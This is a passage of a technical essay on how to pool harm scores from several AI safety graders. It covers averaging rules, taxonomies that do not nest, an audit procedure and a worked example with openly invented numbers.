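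Ma and colleagues write that combining the scorers ensures that a model must rank highly on both to count as robustly harmful. An average doesn't ensure this, because scores of 0.95 and 0.45 give the same 0.70 as two scores of 0.70. Taking the minimum of the two scores does, but the result then depends on whether the minimum is taken before or after averaging over categories. Suppose one scorer gives a model 0.9 on violence and 0.3 on fraud, and the other gives it 0.3 on violence and 0.9 on fraud. Taking the minimum in each category and then averaging gives 0.3. Averaging each scorer's scores over the categories and then taking the minimum gives 0.6.

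Developers can introduce this problem with a single setting. MLflow, a software library for managing machine-learning projects, can combine graders that return categories by majority vote, and graders that return numbers by mean, minimum or maximum. Of the three numerical rules, only the mean has marginalization consistency. In the running example, the graders' maximums for violence and fraud are both 0.55, which add up to 1.10, but their maximum for harm is 0.60.

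Even a plain average depends on what it weights equally. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published AIR-Bench scores for eight models, and within rounding, each model's overall score is the plain average of its scores on the four top-level branches of the AIR 2024 tree. GPT-5 leads Claude 4.5 Sonnet by 0.93 to 0.90. If we instead weight each branch by its number of finest categories, legal and rights-related risks count for almost half of the score, and the lead narrows to 0.923 to 0.919. The order of the eight models stays the same in this case.

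Some indexes also combine different goals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, giving refusals more weight. With an arithmetic mean, such an index is the same whether one combines the two rates for each harm and then averages the results, or averages each rate across harms first. With a harmonic mean, which is pulled toward the lower rate, the results may differ. Suppose a model has rates of 1.0 and 0.5 on one harm and 0.5 and 1.0 on another. With equal weights, the harmonic mean is 0.67 for each harm but 0.75 for the averaged rates.

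### Taxonomies that do not nest

So far every coarse category has been a union of fine ones, but graders from different developers often come with lists that don't fit together this way. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of moderation systems, rejects some earlier taxonomies because they give cyberattacks several entries but put assault, drug offences and harassment into one. If another list did the opposite, neither would be a finer version of the other, but an evaluator could still take the more detailed version of each branch.

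Categories that cross are harder to handle. Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's classifier, has a category for elections, which QCRI's *LLaMA Guard 3* defines as factually incorrect information about voting. AILuminate covers voting under specialized advice, where a response violates the policy if it gives advice without a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is true. Both categories concern voting information, but they divide it along different lines:

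| | Incorrect voting information | Correct voting information |
|---|---|---|
| No disclaimer | Violates both | Violates AILuminate's policy only |
| Disclaimer | Violates Llama Guard's policy only | Violates neither |

The four cells are the common refinement of the two categories. The common refinement of any two partitions consists of every non-empty overlap between a category of one and a category of the other. It is the coarsest partition from which an evaluator can recover both.

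If she skips this and maps "elections" to "electoral advice", the pooled score can suggest serious uncertainty that neither grader has. Suppose a response gives the wrong polling date and adds a disclaimer. A grader using Llama Guard's definition puts the probability of a violation at 0.95, one using AILuminate's puts it at 0.05, and both are right under their own definitions. With the mapping, the linear pool returns 0.50.

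The graders' original scores can't supply the missing information, because separate probabilities for overlapping categories give only a range for their combinations. If two categories each have a probability of 0.30, the probability that an output violates at least one is between 0.30 and 0.60. The evaluator has to ask the graders about the four cells (both categories violated, only the first, only the second, or neither), or estimate from labelled outputs how often the categories overlap. Using only the labels "safe" and "harmful" doesn't help, because the lists disagree about what is safe. For example, an output that gives a correct polling date without a disclaimer violates only AILuminate's policy.

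A common refinement can also become very large. Crossing HarmProfile's 58 categories with AILuminate's 13 (both counts include "safe") gives up to 754 cells, although most would be empty. The extra cells can strengthen the logarithmic pool's tilt toward safe.

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, measured how far two taxonomies overlap. They used a language model to build one from about 575,000 Reddit posts describing harms from AI, with 12 categories and 47 subcategories. Two researchers compared it with the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which experts compiled from the literature. The new taxonomy fully covered 13 of the 24, partly covered eight and missed three. One partly covered subdomain includes cyberattacks and weapons development, but the new taxonomy covers only cyberattacks. It also has categories that MIT's lacks, such as grief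 after the loss of an AI companion.

When one category covers only part of another, a grader's score for one only limits what its score for the other can be. A grader that gives AI-assisted cyberattacks 0.30 must give MIT's broader subdomain at least 0.30, while a grader that gives the subdomain 0.30 could give cyberattacks anything from 0 to 0.30.

Rowe and colleagues compared category names and descriptions, so their counts don't show how many posts would change category. Assigning posts to categories is also uncertain. Two people who checked the 129 labels on a sample of 60 posts reached the same verdict on only 72% of the posts. The posts averaged more than two labels each, so the new taxonomy's categories overlap, and an evaluator would have to pool them as separate yes-or-no questions.

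### An audit procedure

An evaluator can measure how much the order of steps affects her own results:

1. For every output, she stores each grader's full list of fine-level scores, any separate answer about harm in general, and the grader's version and prompt.
2. She computes each verdict by both orders, with the same weights and threshold.
3. She counts the verdicts that flip, in each direction and for each model, because flips in opposite directions cancel in the totals.
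4. She traces each flip by changing one step at a time.

Before starting, she should check that her graders use the same definition of harm. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *HarmMetric Eval* that under some grading prompts a response counts as harmful if it contains unsafe content, while others also require it to address the request in useful detail. They tested nearly 20 graders and metrics, and found that language-model graders tended to overrate the harm of replies that agree to help but contain nothing useful. If one of her graders does this, no pooling rule will correct for it.

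Storing full scores matters because verdicts alone limit what an audit can check. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page offers safety judgments on 400 requests for each of 81 models. Anyone can use these to recompute a model's violation rate with different category weights. But each reply has only one classifier's safe-or-unsafe judgment, so nobody can use the data to compare orders of pooling.

OpenAI says it will continuously upgrade the model behind its moderation service and warns that policies based on the model's scores may need recalibration. An evaluator who wants to repeat an audit should therefore use a dated version of the grader if one exists.

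### A worked audit on invented outputs

Suppose two models, A and B, each produce 20 outputs. Two graders divide their probability among safe, violence and fraud, and answer a separate prompt about harm in general. The evaluator uses the logarithmic pool with equal weights and flags anything above 0.5. All the numbers are invented. Every method clears 32 of the 40 outputs, and the graders' scores for the other eight are:

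| Output | Grader 1: safe / violence / fraud | Grader 2: safe / violence / fraud | Direct answers on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.10 / 0.85 / 0.05 | 0.20 / 0.75 / 0.05 | 0.90, 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.40 / 0.55 / 0.05 | 0.40 / 0.05 / 0.55 | 0.60, 0.60 |
| A3 | 0.35 / 0.60 / 0.05 | 0.45 / 0.05 / 0.50 | 0.65, 0.55 |
| A4 | 0.30 / 0.05 / 0.65 | 0.45 / 0.50 / 0.05 | 0.70, 0.55 |
| A5 | 0.60 / 0.05 / 0.35 | 0.55 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.80, 0.45 |
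| B1 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.85 | 0.20 / 0.05 / 0.75 | 0.90, 0.80 |
| B2 | 0.20 / 0.05 / 0.75 | 0.25 / 0.05 / 0.70 | 0.80, 0.75 |
| B3 | 0.30 / 0.35 / 0.35 | 0.30 / 0.35 / 0.35 | 0.70, 0.70 |

She computes four figures for each output, changing one step each time. First, she pools the graders' direct answers. Second, she replaces each direct answer with the sum of that grader's violence and fraud scores, and pools the sums. Third, she pools the violence scores and the fraud scores separately, then adds the two results. Fourth, she compares each of those two results with the threshold instead of adding them, as a service does when it flags an input if any category passes the threshold.

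| Output | Pool direct answers | Add, then pool | Pool, then add | Highest single harm after pooling | Cause of the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.807 | |
| A2 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.453 | 0.227 | Pooling rule |
| A3 | 0.601 | 0.601 | 0.455 | 0.238 | Pooling rule |
| A4 | 0.628 | 0.628 | 0.479 | 0.255 | Pooling rule |
| A5 | 0.644 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.375 | Incoherent grader |
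| B1 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.807 | |
| B2 | 0.776 | 0.776 | 0.776 | 0.726 | |
| B3 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.350 | Threshold |
| Violation rate, model A | 25% | 20% | 5% | 5% | |
| Violation rate, model B | 15% | 15% | 15% | 10% | |

Model A looks worse than B if she groups before pooling, and better if she pools first. On AILuminate's scale, with B as the reference, A would be rated Fair by the direct answers, Good if she groups and then pools, and Very Good if she pools and then groups.

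On A5, grader 1 put harm at 0.80 when asked directly but gave violence and fraud a total of only 0.40. She can ask the grader again in different words or repair its scores. On A2, A3 and A4, the graders agree that harm is more likely than not but disagree about which kind. Switching to the linear pool confirms this diagnosis, because the harm probability for all three then stays above 0.5 in either order. B3 flips even though the graders agree on everything, because neither kind of harm passes the threshold by itself.

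An output can have more than one of these causes. If it has both an incoherent grader and a disagreement about the kind of harm, the evaluator could identify a different cause if she changes the pooling rule first. She should make the changes in the same order for every output, and look separately at any flip that disappears when she reverses that order.

She needs human labels to learn which order is right, since the audit alone can't show this. She needs them only for the outputs whose verdicts flip, because the methods make the same mistakes on all the others. Here the first and last methods differ on five outputs. If people judged all five harmless, that would favour the last method, but five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in 16. In a real audit, she should have at least a few dozen flipped verdicts before she draws conclusions.

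An organization that keeps its pooling rule confidential can run the same audit. MLCommons could publish how many of AILuminate's verdicts flip and still not name its evaluators or reveal how it combines their judgments.

### Choosing a rule for a purpose

An evaluator who reports at many levels should use the linear pool, with the same weights for every category. She should also consider publishing the average pooled probability of each harm instead of the share of outputs above a threshold. Her rates for violence and fraud then add up to her rate for harm. One drawback is that the linear pool is too cautious when the graders are calibrated. Another is that averaging probabilities carries small errors into the published rate. If the pool gives every harmless output a 0.05 probability of harm, a safe model has a published harm rate of 5%, whereas a threshold of one half would give 0%.

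If she expects evidence to keep arriving after the graders have finished, as a team investigating suspicious accounts would, the logarithmic pool is more convenient because she can update the pooled result without going back to the graders. But her harm rate will then depend on how finely she divides harm, as model A's did, so she has to fix the finest partition in advance or report a range of probabilities.

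For rare and severe harms, it is safer to block an output whenever any grader passes its own threshold, because averaging can hide a warning from the one grader that detects the danger. Suppose a specialist gives weapons development a probability of 0.60 and eight general graders give it 0.01 each. With equal weights, the linear pool returns 0.076 and the logarithmic pool 0.017. If missing such an output is 50 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the evaluator should block above 1/51, or about 0.020, so the logarithmic pool would let it through.

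Blocking every output that any grader flags causes more false alarms. If each of nine graders wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs and their errors are independent, the rule blocks 8.6% of them. Using only three graders that have done well on that particular harm cuts this to 3%, and people can review the outputs that are still blocked. False alarms also make the share of blocked outputs a poor estimate of a model's violation rate, just as they distort AILuminate's ratios. A developer who needs both a filter and a published rate can apply separate rules to the same stored scores, but will then have to explain why the filter blocks outputs that the published rate counts as safe.
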